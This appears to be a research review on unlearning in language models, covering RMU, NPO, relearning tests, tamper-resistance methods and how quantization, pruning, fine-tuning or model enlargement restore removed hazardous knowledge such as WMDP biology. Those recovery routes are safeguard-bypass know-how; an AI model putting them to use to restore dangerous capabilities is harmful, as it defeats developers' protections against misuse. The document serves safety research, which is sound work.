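Most attempts to remove knowledge from a language model adjust its weights instead of deleting them. An unlearning method trains the finished model a little further, so that it does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set. Most methods minimise some version of

forget loss + α · retain loss

where α sets how much the retained abilities count. If the model then fails questions on the forget set, the training may have erased the knowledge from its weights, or it may have added a small change that keeps the knowledge from reaching the output. A change of the second kind gives an open-weight model little protection, because anyone who reverses it gets the knowledge back.

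### Three unlearning objectives

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by moving each weight in the direction that makes the forget-set text less likely. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, and eventually the model breaks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied it to a language model trained on the Harry Potter novels. The model stopped reciting the books, but its score on related questions it was meant to keep answering fell from 66.9 to 0. Researchers therefore usually add a retain term, a combination known as gradient difference.

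*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a gentler alternative, NPO. It borrows from the training that teaches chatbots to prefer good answers to bad ones, but uses only the bad ones. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The loss on that answer, as written in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), is

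(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive setting. This can't fall below zero. Its slope, which determines how hard training pushes the answer's log-probability down, is 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the slope, the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the slope is about 0.02 by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so training has nearly stopped pushing. As β approaches zero, the slope stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

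Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Proud and Fram used a version that, for a single layer, minimises

‖h/n − c·u‖² on forget text + (α/n²) · ( ‖h − h₀‖² on related text + ‖h − h₀‖² on general text )

with each squared difference averaged over the words in the text.

- h is the list of numbers that leaves the layer, and h₀ is what the original model produces there for the same text.
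- u is a random direction of length 1, chosen once and then fixed. n is the average size of h on the forget text before unlearning, and c sets how far to push. With c = 5, the value Proud and Fram used for Perl, the first term is smallest when forget text produces a meaningless signal five times as large as normal.
- The other two terms penalise any change in the layer's output on text the model should still handle. For Perl, the related text was code in a neighbouring language.

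None of these objectives depends on where the model stores the knowledge. Training can satisfy them by blocking the answer or scrambling one layer's output, and the retain terms favour the solution that changes the model least. When hiding a fact takes a smaller change than erasing it, we should expect these methods to hide it.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave deletion a precise meaning. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that the true date had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning had really deleted the date, the final weights would give no clue as to which of the two the model had once learned. In symbols,

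I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U the unlearning method, Y the correct answer and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Guo and colleagues had used the same logic with facts about which sports athletes play. The test relies on free-lunch learning, in which practising some associations restores others.

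The model was Llama 3 8B, and it had learned three of the sets of facts in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions filtered to remove overlaps. Deeb and Roger unlearned each set with gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, and compared versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. They retrained on 628 facts, tested on 157 others and calculated

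recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. That slightly overstates how much accuracy returned, because guessing already scores 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which keeps 83% of the original's accuracy above guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years.

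The fourth set, the birth years of invented people, gave a different result. The researchers first taught these facts to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to chance, after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it remained high after RMU. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the birthdays came back too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some of the invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the information did not come back.

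Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The birthdays were also unconnected to anything else the model knew, which might have made them easier to remove. Mixing invented facts into a model's original training data would help distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, experiments on planted facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is. This weakens some of the best evidence on whether location matters, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues, and Boglioni and colleagues, all planted the facts they tried to remove.

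Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Because unlearning didn't change the first half, the birthdays had to still be in the weights. Unlearning lowered accuracy on them from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that are each hidden separately. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide them into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

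In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues similarly found that current unlearning methods mostly hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, ran one of the broadest tests so far. They wanted a method that could remove a capability from a finished model, leave neighbouring skills intact and withstand further training, but no method did all three. Their targets were harmless: geography, made-up facts about film directors, and programming in Perl, which they graded by running the model's programs. In the Perl experiments, an edit counted as selective if success rates in Python and Bash, two other programming languages, each fell by less than 10 percentage points and the loss on general text rose by less than 0.05.

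Some of the failures appeared as soon as the researchers changed the form of the question. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159. A smaller model then suggested possible answers, and the trained models had to say yes or no to each. When the right answer was among the suggestions, they favoured it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the intact model. This was less of a leak than it seems, because the smaller model did slightly better without them. Over all 159 facts, the full procedure was right 83.7% of the time, while taking the smaller model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time.

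In eight RMU runs that edited a late layer, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct sentence completion fell to between 47% and 60%, but asking them yes-or-no questions still revealed the right answer for every fact. This fits Guo and colleagues' account of recall, in which an edit that late blocks only one way of retrieving a fact. Although the suppression was only partial, all 24 RMU settings tried on geography damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

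Models trained to hide film directors showed the same gap between producing an answer and recognising it. After Proud and Fram removed the refusals, these models named the right director at most 46% of the time, but picked the right one from four options 94–99% of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different questions and because Proud and Fram chose how to remove the refusals by selecting for high recognition.

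### Gentle edits and sudden collapses

In principle, a developer could unlearn a skill gradually and stop just before neighbouring skills suffer, but Perl was hard to remove this way. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 94% to 46% over 367 training steps, then to 11% in the next six. RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal response to unwanted text towards random noise, was even more abrupt. In each of eight runs, the share of Perl ability lost jumped from 55–64% to 76–93% in a single step.

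Wide edits also damaged other languages. Proud and Fram tried to stop five all-layer RMU runs after the model lost Perl but before its Bash got much worse. In three of them, Bash declined too far first. They added Bash to the retain set and tried five more runs, and the same thing happened in all five. The two sets of runs weren't a controlled comparison, but protecting a related skill evidently takes more than adding examples of it to the retain set.

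Editing one early layer worked much better. Perl ability declined smoothly, and failed programs still looked like Perl. This edit succeeded in all five runs, but eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability each time. Wider edits stayed within the damage limits in at most two of five runs. The gentle edits spared Python and Bash but left Perl easy to recover, while stronger ones also damaged the neighbouring languages. The number of layers may not fully explain the difference, since the wider edits also differed in position and overall strength.

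### Four attempts to find the right weights

In theory, a method that found the weights behind a skill could edit them heavily and leave the rest alone. Proud and Fram tried four such methods, and none had a clear advantage over untargeted edits.

Two of them were the component deletions described earlier, which damaged neighbouring facts before removing much. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy on the film directors by about 70 percentage points, roughly three times as much, though the researchers didn't check how much damage it had done by that point.

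PISCES, the third method, finds internal features associated with a concept and edits the weights that produce them. Proud and Fram used it to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The edited models resisted relearning better than models treated with RMU, but so did several models with the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore depend on the type of edit and little on which features it targets.

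The last attempt used a model with 67 million parameters that has separate entries for some names in its vocabulary table. Resetting 140 of these entries cut recall of the associated facts to 6%. Copying the entries from a similar model brought recall back to around 80%, but the copied entries contained knowledge of their own, because they also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained on data without those names. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the knowledge had survived in deeper layers. The approach also wouldn't transfer well to larger models, which usually split names into pieces. Only 1 of 307 names that Proud and Fram checked had its own entry in Qwen3.

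These models had between 67 million and 8 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Kimi K3. Size could matter, since Orgad and colleagues separated harmful answers more cleanly in larger models. Writing Perl is also a much narrower skill than planning a cyberattack or developing a pathogen, and Proud and Fram tried a limited set of methods. Their results therefore can't show that unlearning must fail in a frontier model. They conclude that unlearning a finished model "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today", which seems fair because the methods failed even on easier targets.

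### How rounding can bring knowledge back

Hidden knowledge can also return without any retraining. People who run models on their own computers often quantize them first, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A simple method takes a group of weights, divides the range up to the largest one into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest step:

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

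stored weight = Δ · round(w/Δ)

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.2, the step is 0.025 at 4 bits and about 0.0016 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.030 to 0.027. At 8 bits, the two values are stored as 0.0297 and 0.0266, so the change survives. At 4 bits, both become 0.025, and the edited weight is identical to the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with a retain term, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 4-bit quantization raised the average to 83%. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

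| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, trained to keep its old outputs on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, trained to keep its old outputs on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
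| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

The second row is a control. Quantization didn't help a model that had never learned the novels, so the recovered text must have been in the unlearned models' weights all along. More sophisticated 4-bit methods, which use sample text to choose their rounding, gave similar results on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small edits. Developers use tiny training steps and a retain term to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights barely move. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change and then move by a whole rounding step. If every weight changed by a hundredth of a rounding step, about one in a hundred would still cross. Some of the edit therefore survives in a much noisier form, and the amount of forgetting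 that survives may differ between methods.

Quantization is less likely to undo larger edits, but larger edits do more damage. Zhang and colleagues made bigger changes to only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. One version's recitation score stayed at about 16 after 4-bit quantization, while a comparable model without this treatment had reached 75.6. In another version, the treatment reduced the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

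Ordinary 16-bit storage can have a milder effect. Developers often train at 32 bits and release the model in a 16-bit format called bf16, which discards any change smaller than roughly 0.2–0.4% of a weight's size. In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs with two gentle methods, the probability of correct programs had fallen 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved 16-bit copies than in the models during training. Rounding also removed 82% of the Perl ability recovered by their gentlest retraining, but almost none of the ability recovered by somewhat stronger retraining, so it is no defence against relearning. The share of changes that rounding erases doesn't reliably show how much behaviour will change. In another experiment, rounding erased 37–41% of the intended changes and the models' behaviour hardly shifted. Developers therefore have to test the exact version that people will download, and the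 compressed versions people are likely to make from it.

### Pruning can delete the edit

Magnitude pruning can undo unlearning for a related reason. Suppose a weight was 0.0002 in the original model, too small to matter, and unlearning raised it to 0.003 to help block an answer. That is still small compared with the model's other weights, so pruning sets it to zero, which is close to its original value. If pruning leaves the larger weights that hold the knowledge in place, the model can answer again.

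Pruning has restored unlearned knowledge in practice, at least for planted facts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on facts about invented authors, three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and a variant of NPO) each reduced the average probability of correct answers to below 10%. Moderate magnitude pruning then raised it above 90% for all three. Gradient difference made many of its largest changes to the model's smallest weights, which magnitude pruning deletes first. Pruning left the models' other abilities largely intact, so a developer checking ordinary performance would have seen no sign that the knowledge had returned.

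An engineer who prunes an unlearned model to save memory might therefore restore a dangerous capability by accident.

### A method designed for 4-bit storage

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) introduces MANSU, an unlearning method designed to survive quantization. It finds the ten feed-forward layers that contribute most to a model's answers on the forget set and trains only those layers, except for the 1% of their weights that matter most for the retain set. It then enlarges every weight change smaller than the rounding step to the size of that step.

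On Llama-3.1-8B, MANSU reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 76.3% to 43.0%, and quantizing the model to 4 bits reduced it further, to 39.0%. MMLU accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.3%. The forgetting was far from complete, and Qwen3-8B still scored 58.1% on the biology questions after quantization, down from 80.3%. MANSU also wasn't very selective on material close to the target, since the Llama model's accuracy on WMDP questions it was supposed to retain fell from 76.3% to 52.3%.

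MANSU's advantage over older methods is smaller than the paper suggests. NPO lowered the same Llama model's accuracy to 44.3%, and then to 42.3% at 4 bits, with an MMLU score of 56.3%, though it did much more harm to Qwen3-8B. Across the rival methods, WMDP accuracy rebounded by more than 6 points in only two tests, both on Qwen3-8B and cybersecurity. These rebounds are much smaller than those Zhang and colleagues saw, perhaps because reciting a novel and answering multiple-choice questions measure different things. The guarantee that every change survives is also too strong. The 4-bit format that MANSU targets has unevenly spaced values, and the method uses the smallest gap, so rounding can still erase a change of that size where the gaps are wider.

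MANSU provides some evidence that location matters. When Sadhu and colleagues applied it to a random part of the network of the same size, the model forgot less biology, scoring 50.0% on those questions, and lost more general ability, scoring 47.0% on MMLU. Choosing the location had a clearer benefit here than in Proud and Fram's tests of four methods, although this comparison uses only one random choice. The main experiments don't include relearning, so they show that the edit survives compression but not that it would survive further training on biology.

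### Are sparse networks easier to unlearn?

The order could also be reversed, so that the developer prunes first and unlearns afterwards. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, found that this helped in small image classifiers. Their standard of comparison was a network retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. For gradient ascent on one training example, they showed that the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights is at most on the order of

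η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m)

where η is the step size, t the number of training steps, m the mask of surviving weights, θₜ − θ₀ how far training moved the weights, and σ(m) the sharpest curvature of the loss among the survivors. Deleting weights shrinks the last two factors, so the limit falls. This is an upper bound, and a lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but the experiments mostly agreed with it.

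Jia and colleagues removed one of ten image classes from an intact ResNet-18 and from one with 95% of its weights pruned. The table shows how often each network then misclassified training images from that class. The retrained network misclassified all of them.

| Unlearning method | Intact network | 95% sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 22.5% | 73.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% |
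| Adding noise to weights the other classes need least | 79.9% | 94.8% |
| Estimating the effect of the removed images and subtracting it | 87.8% | 99.5% |

Fine-tuning benefited the most from sparsity, presumably because a network with few spare weights has to overwrite its old knowledge to keep improving on the other classes. Fine-tuning on clean data also removed a backdoor more effectively at 90% sparsity, which is consistent with the results of fine-pruning. Sparsity reduced test accuracy only modestly except with gradient ascent, where accuracy fell from 86.6% in the intact network to 82.6% in the sparse one.

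These tests measured whether the network had forgotten, but not how easily it would relearn. Stone and Jupp's theorem suggests that a pruned network would relearn more easily, so sparsity might make a skill easier to remove and also easier to bring back. Pruning language models to anything near this level of sparsity also isn't an option, because even the best pruning methods leave them badly damaged.

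The gains also depended on how the network was pruned. Jia and colleagues got them by deleting the smallest weights in one step. Iterative pruning, the repeated cycle of training and deletion used to find lottery tickets, gave more accurate networks but no improvement in unlearning, and its results got worse as sparsity rose. Their explanation is that every cycle trains on the data to be forgotten, so that data influences which weights are kept.

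In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern of pruned weights itself retains a trace of deleted data. They pruned a ResNet-18 to 60% sparsity, then trained and pruned it again without 5% of the data. Only about 58% of the pruned weights were the same both times. Ordinary unlearning can't remove this trace, because it changes the surviving weights and leaves the zeros where they are. Supermasks show that a pattern of pruned weights can in principle contain everything a network has learned.

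The 58% figure is weak evidence that the missing data caused the difference. If the figure is a share of the deleted weights, two random patterns at 60% sparsity would overlap by about 60%. The useful comparison would be with two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights, which might differ just as much.

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove the trace by giving the pruned weights new random values, running unlearning on the whole network and pruning it again. They measured how far the result was from a network trained and pruned without the deleted data. At 60% sparsity, the distance started at 19.68. One of the six unlearning methods reduced it to 16.85, and the other five left it between 19.32 and 19.68. If most of the difference between the two patterns comes from chance, we shouldn't expect any unlearning method to remove it.

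## Can a finished model be hardened against relearning?

If retraining brings removed skills back, a developer could try to change how the model responds to retraining. Several research groups have tried to build models that relearn a chosen skill slowly or not at all but learn everything else at the normal rate. Preserving other learning matters because people want open weights largely to fine-tune them.

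Engineers who prune networks want them to recover well from the damage, but a hardened model has to recover badly from one particular kind of damage and stay normal in every other respect.

### Simulating the attack during training

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a released model to give an adversary no head start on a chosen harmful task. They measured this against a network with random weights:

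head start = best score after retraining the released model − best score after training a random network

Both networks train on the same small dataset, and "best" means the best result across all the training settings the adversary tries. A perfect defence reduces the head start to zero or below.

Their method runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop copies the current model and trains the copy on the harmful task for a few steps, as an adversary would. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to minimise

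loss on the wanted task − average loss on the harmful task during the simulated attack

so that the next simulated attack goes worse while the wanted skill survives.

They tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model had to keep identifying people's professions but resist learning to identify their gender. The researchers replaced the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a random network learned the gender task from ten examples. The hardening simulated attacks of only 16 steps. Real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings, but the hardened model still learned to identify gender about as badly as a random network did. Removing gender information without simulating any retraining gave no protection.

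Maximising the loss on the harmful task can also backfire. When a question has only two possible answers, an adversary can get the right one by reversing the answer of a model that is always wrong. Henderson and colleagues added a correction for this.

A large language model couldn't match a random network without losing its English too, so later work set a lower standard.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They assumed an adversary who can change any weight but won't spend a large fraction of what the original training cost, since that adversary could train a model without safeguards. They first unlearned the hazardous knowledge in an ordinary way. Then came 750 rounds of training against simulated 64-step attacks, which minimised

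λ₁ · average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is what they become after the simulated fine-tuning. L_retain keeps the model's predictions and internal activity on harmless text close to normal. An exact gradient for the first term would have to trace each weight's influence through all 64 steps. TAR treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights instead, so it computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The approach borrows from a technique for finding weights that learn new tasks quickly, and reverses its goal.

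The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximising the model's uncertainty about hazardous text after the attack worked better, and the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

They then ran up to 26 different attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP and on the parts of MMLU unrelated to each target, with RMU for comparison.

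| Target | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Unrelated MMLU, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR resisted relearning far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, about a quarter of the model's margin above guessing. RMU lowered them by at most 1.5 points. Few developers would accept a loss as large as TAR's in a model they hoped people would use.

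TAR also did worse than its average against attacks that trained small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights, and against some learning rates (step sizes) outside the range it had simulated. Tamirisa and colleagues expected later work to fix these gaps easily. TAR also did little to protect refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the hardened model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary one. The hardened model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

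### What happened at other learning rates

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that defences of this kind fail under systematic testing. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also tested ten earlier methods in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They retrained each model on hazardous biology at up to five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest, and counted the training steps until it scored 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

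Two of the methods aim for durable removal but work differently from TAR. RepNoise, the noise-based method that Proud and Fram also tried, is meant to leave nothing useful for retraining to build on. Fan, Jia and colleagues proposed the other in 2025. It combines the unlearning objective NPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM finds the small change to the weights that would most undo the unlearning, then trains the model to keep the knowledge suppressed even after that change. If this works, the model ends up in a flat region of the loss, where small weight changes have little effect.

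| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate | Fewest steps to 60% at any learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not unlearned | 48.2% | Reached 60% in 93 steps | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 40 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |

TAR failed within about 130 steps at every learning rate except the lowest, where it looked almost unbreakable. Testing only the lowest rate would have made it seem an excellent defence. The same was true to a lesser degree of SAM, which seemed to help at the lowest rate but withstood only three more steps than plain NPO at the attacker's best rate.

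Rosati and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate these failures, since Rosati also led the work on RepNoise. But they may have tuned TAR less carefully than Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed it on Llama 3 rather than the Llama 3.1 used in this test. TAR still took nearly three times as many steps to undo as RMU, so simulating attacks helped somewhat. The test also partly measures ordinary learning, since even a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data reached 60% in 126 steps.

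Some of Frankle and Carbin's lottery tickets were similarly sensitive to the learning rate. How well a set of weights learns depends on the training procedure as well as the weights. There is no obvious reason to expect a defence tuned to one procedure to hold against another, and whoever downloads the model chooses the procedure.

### Making training slow

Rosati and colleagues also explained why so many of these defences are weak, by treating all of them as attempts to slow training down. For a smooth loss, the standard bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs grows in proportion to

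(L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ / ε)²

where θ₀ is the released weights, θ* is the weights where retraining ends up, L is the steepest curvature of the loss and ε is how small the gradient has to become. A defender can try to increase the distance or the curvature.

Distance is the more intuitive choice, because retraining should have further to go if unlearning moves the weights far from where they started. Among Kodama and colleagues' toy networks, the distilled ones had moved furthest and were the hardest to retrain. Rosati and colleagues doubt that this works in large models. A pretrained model is already close to weights that would do well on almost any task, so the distance is small to begin with, and methods designed to increase it have failed. The defender also has to keep the model's other skills intact, which presumably limits how far the weights can move.

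The formula also gives a reason to doubt SAM, because flattening the loss lets an attacker take larger steps. This doesn't strictly contradict the case for flatness, since SAM flattens the unlearning loss and the formula concerns the retraining loss. But SAM's poor results fit the formula better than the case for flatness.

The remaining option is to increase the curvature. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by a weight of 1. Replacing that weight with two weights in a row, 1,000 and 0.001, leaves the output unchanged. But a small change to the second weight now has a thousand times the effect on the output, so the curvature of a squared error in that direction is a million times greater. The largest safe step size shrinks by the same factor. If the whole network uses one step size, a step size small enough to be safe barely moves the other weights, and a normal one destroys the model's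 performance.

Rosati and colleagues built a method called SpecDef on this principle. It multiplies the strongest 25 directions in each of five randomly chosen layers by a large number and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. With a multiplier of 10,000 on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, retraining wrecked the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates. Retraining with each of three more sophisticated optimizers also failed once the multiplier was large enough. Scores on MMLU and other general tests hardly changed, and treating a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

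SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, so it achieves only half of the original aim. Simple quantization also destroys a treated model, which would rule out one of the usual ways to fit it on a small computer.

SpecDef also offers little security. Someone who knows about the change can restore normal training by making the model larger, and the extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. In a 360-million-parameter model with every layer treated, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million made it about ten times as large. Rosati and colleagues proved that, under fairly standard assumptions about the network, any defence that works by slowing convergence has this weakness. They recommend such defences for preventing accidents, not for stopping a determined adversary.

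### Changing what the examples don't share

Another approach is to choose more carefully what unlearning changes. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous text and divided it into components, a few of which accounted for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed these dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. The many minor components changed little during unlearning, and retraining reversed less of that change.

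Their analysis, which treats the model as approximately linear, predicts that after T steps of retraining the share of the change recovered along component k is

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, the first will have recovered 99% of its change when the second has recovered only 4.5%. Dominant components are mostly what the examples have in common, so changing them is easy to undo for the same reason as the removal along one common direction described earlier.

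Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activity before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to disrupt the minor ones. Like Deeb and Roger, they tested it by retraining the model on four-fifths of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows the results for cybersecurity. MLP Breaking is an unlearning objective that makes the outputs of feed-forward layers unlike the originals. CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique, filters common directions out of each weight update.

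| Method | MMLU | WMDP before retraining | WMDP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU barely helped plain RMU. Most of the durability came from CIR, though MCU added a useful amount. In biology, the full combination scored 26.4% after retraining, which is close to chance, and its MMLU score was only 0.6 points below the original. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components gave 29.7%, so the choice of components mattered. MCU also narrowed the gap between the two WMDP scores in Gemma and Qwen models.

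These results combine durability with selectivity much better than TAR's did. However, Deeb and Roger's test can miss facts that are each hidden separately, and MCU is designed to make its changes in directions specific to individual examples. A low score could therefore mean either that the facts are gone or that each is still in the weights but hidden separately. Either would hinder an attacker who doesn't already have the missing facts, but the difference would matter if something other than retraining could expose the hidden facts, as quantization and pruning have done with other unlearning methods. Xiao and colleagues left quantization to future work.

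### Blocking a skill the model doesn't have yet

A developer might also want to stop a model from learning something it has never known. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tried to do this by cutting off the gradients through which the model would learn. They briefly fine-tuned a disposable copy on examples of the forbidden subject, noted which neurons became more active and discarded the copy. Then they trained the original model to push the inputs of those neurons far below zero on the forbidden subject. The activation function is almost flat there, and the gradient that reaches a neuron's weights is proportional to

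c · φ′(u) · h

where h is the neuron's input, φ′(u) is the slope of the activation function and c depends on the rest of the network. If the slope is close to zero, training hardly changes those weights. The same thing happened by accident in the backdoored classifiers, where retraining on clean data couldn't reach the idle neurons that held the backdoor.

The seal was only partial. In one model, the average slope at the chosen neurons fell by about 24%. The seal left ordinary learning intact. After two passes of fine-tuning on harmless data, three sealed models had losses within 0.005 of those of unsealed models.

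The researchers tested prevention using facts about invented authors and let the attacker fine-tune for ten passes. The defender and the attacker usually had different facts about the same authors. For the Llama models, the researchers measured the most the attacker could make the model reproduce, on a 100-point scale, without the model losing over a tenth of its general ability. The defence lowered this from 50.1 to 27.9 in the smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, but raised it from 53.7 to 86.2 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the score after five passes was 90.9 without a defence and 92.9 with one. It fell to 45.1 only when the defender had trained on the attacker's exact data, which no real defender could count on having.

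Li and colleagues also unlearned WMDP's biology from Zephyr-7B and retrained it for up to 150 steps at one learning rate. After 125 steps, their method scored 34.1%, against 65.4% for the undefended model. But RMU, which has no protection against retraining, scored 34.8%, so the attack was too weak to distinguish a hardened model from an unhardened one. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to the same model and retrained it at a higher learning rate. Within 200 steps, it regained nearly all of its biology score.

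### Is a higher price worth having?

Most people who work on these defences accept that someone with enough data and patience can get the skill back, but they think making this harder is still useful. Henderson and colleagues argue that every imperfect safeguard adds to the data, computing and expertise an adversary needs, and that several together may deter many people. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

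The case for hardening a model is strongest for accidental relearning. McKinney and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored the biology scores of models treated with RMU and with another method, ELM. Someone with no interest in pathogens could therefore bring back the removed knowledge without noticing. A defence that withstood only this kind of training would be worth having, even if a clever attacker could defeat it.

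The argument is weaker against deliberate misuse. Only one person has to restore the skill, because they can then share the model, as people already do with the modified open models that Casper and colleagues describe. Henderson and colleagues also concede, in discussing access controls, that malicious users can switch to an equally capable open model if one exists. Restoring a skill has also taken very little computation so far. The strongest defence in the table of learning rates withstood 43 more training steps than the weakest, on a model that fits on a single large graphics card. Rosati and colleagues think that even a defence that took a substantial training budget to overcome would deter only people with little skill or money, not a state trying to develop weapons.

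### Reapplying the removal on a hosted model

Some companies keep a model's weights but let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers. This can undo unlearning just as it does in an open model, but the company has a more modest option than hardening the model: it can apply the removal again afterwards.

McKinney and colleagues tested a cheap way to do this. The company stores the difference between the unlearned model and the original, then adds it to each customer's version:

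final weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

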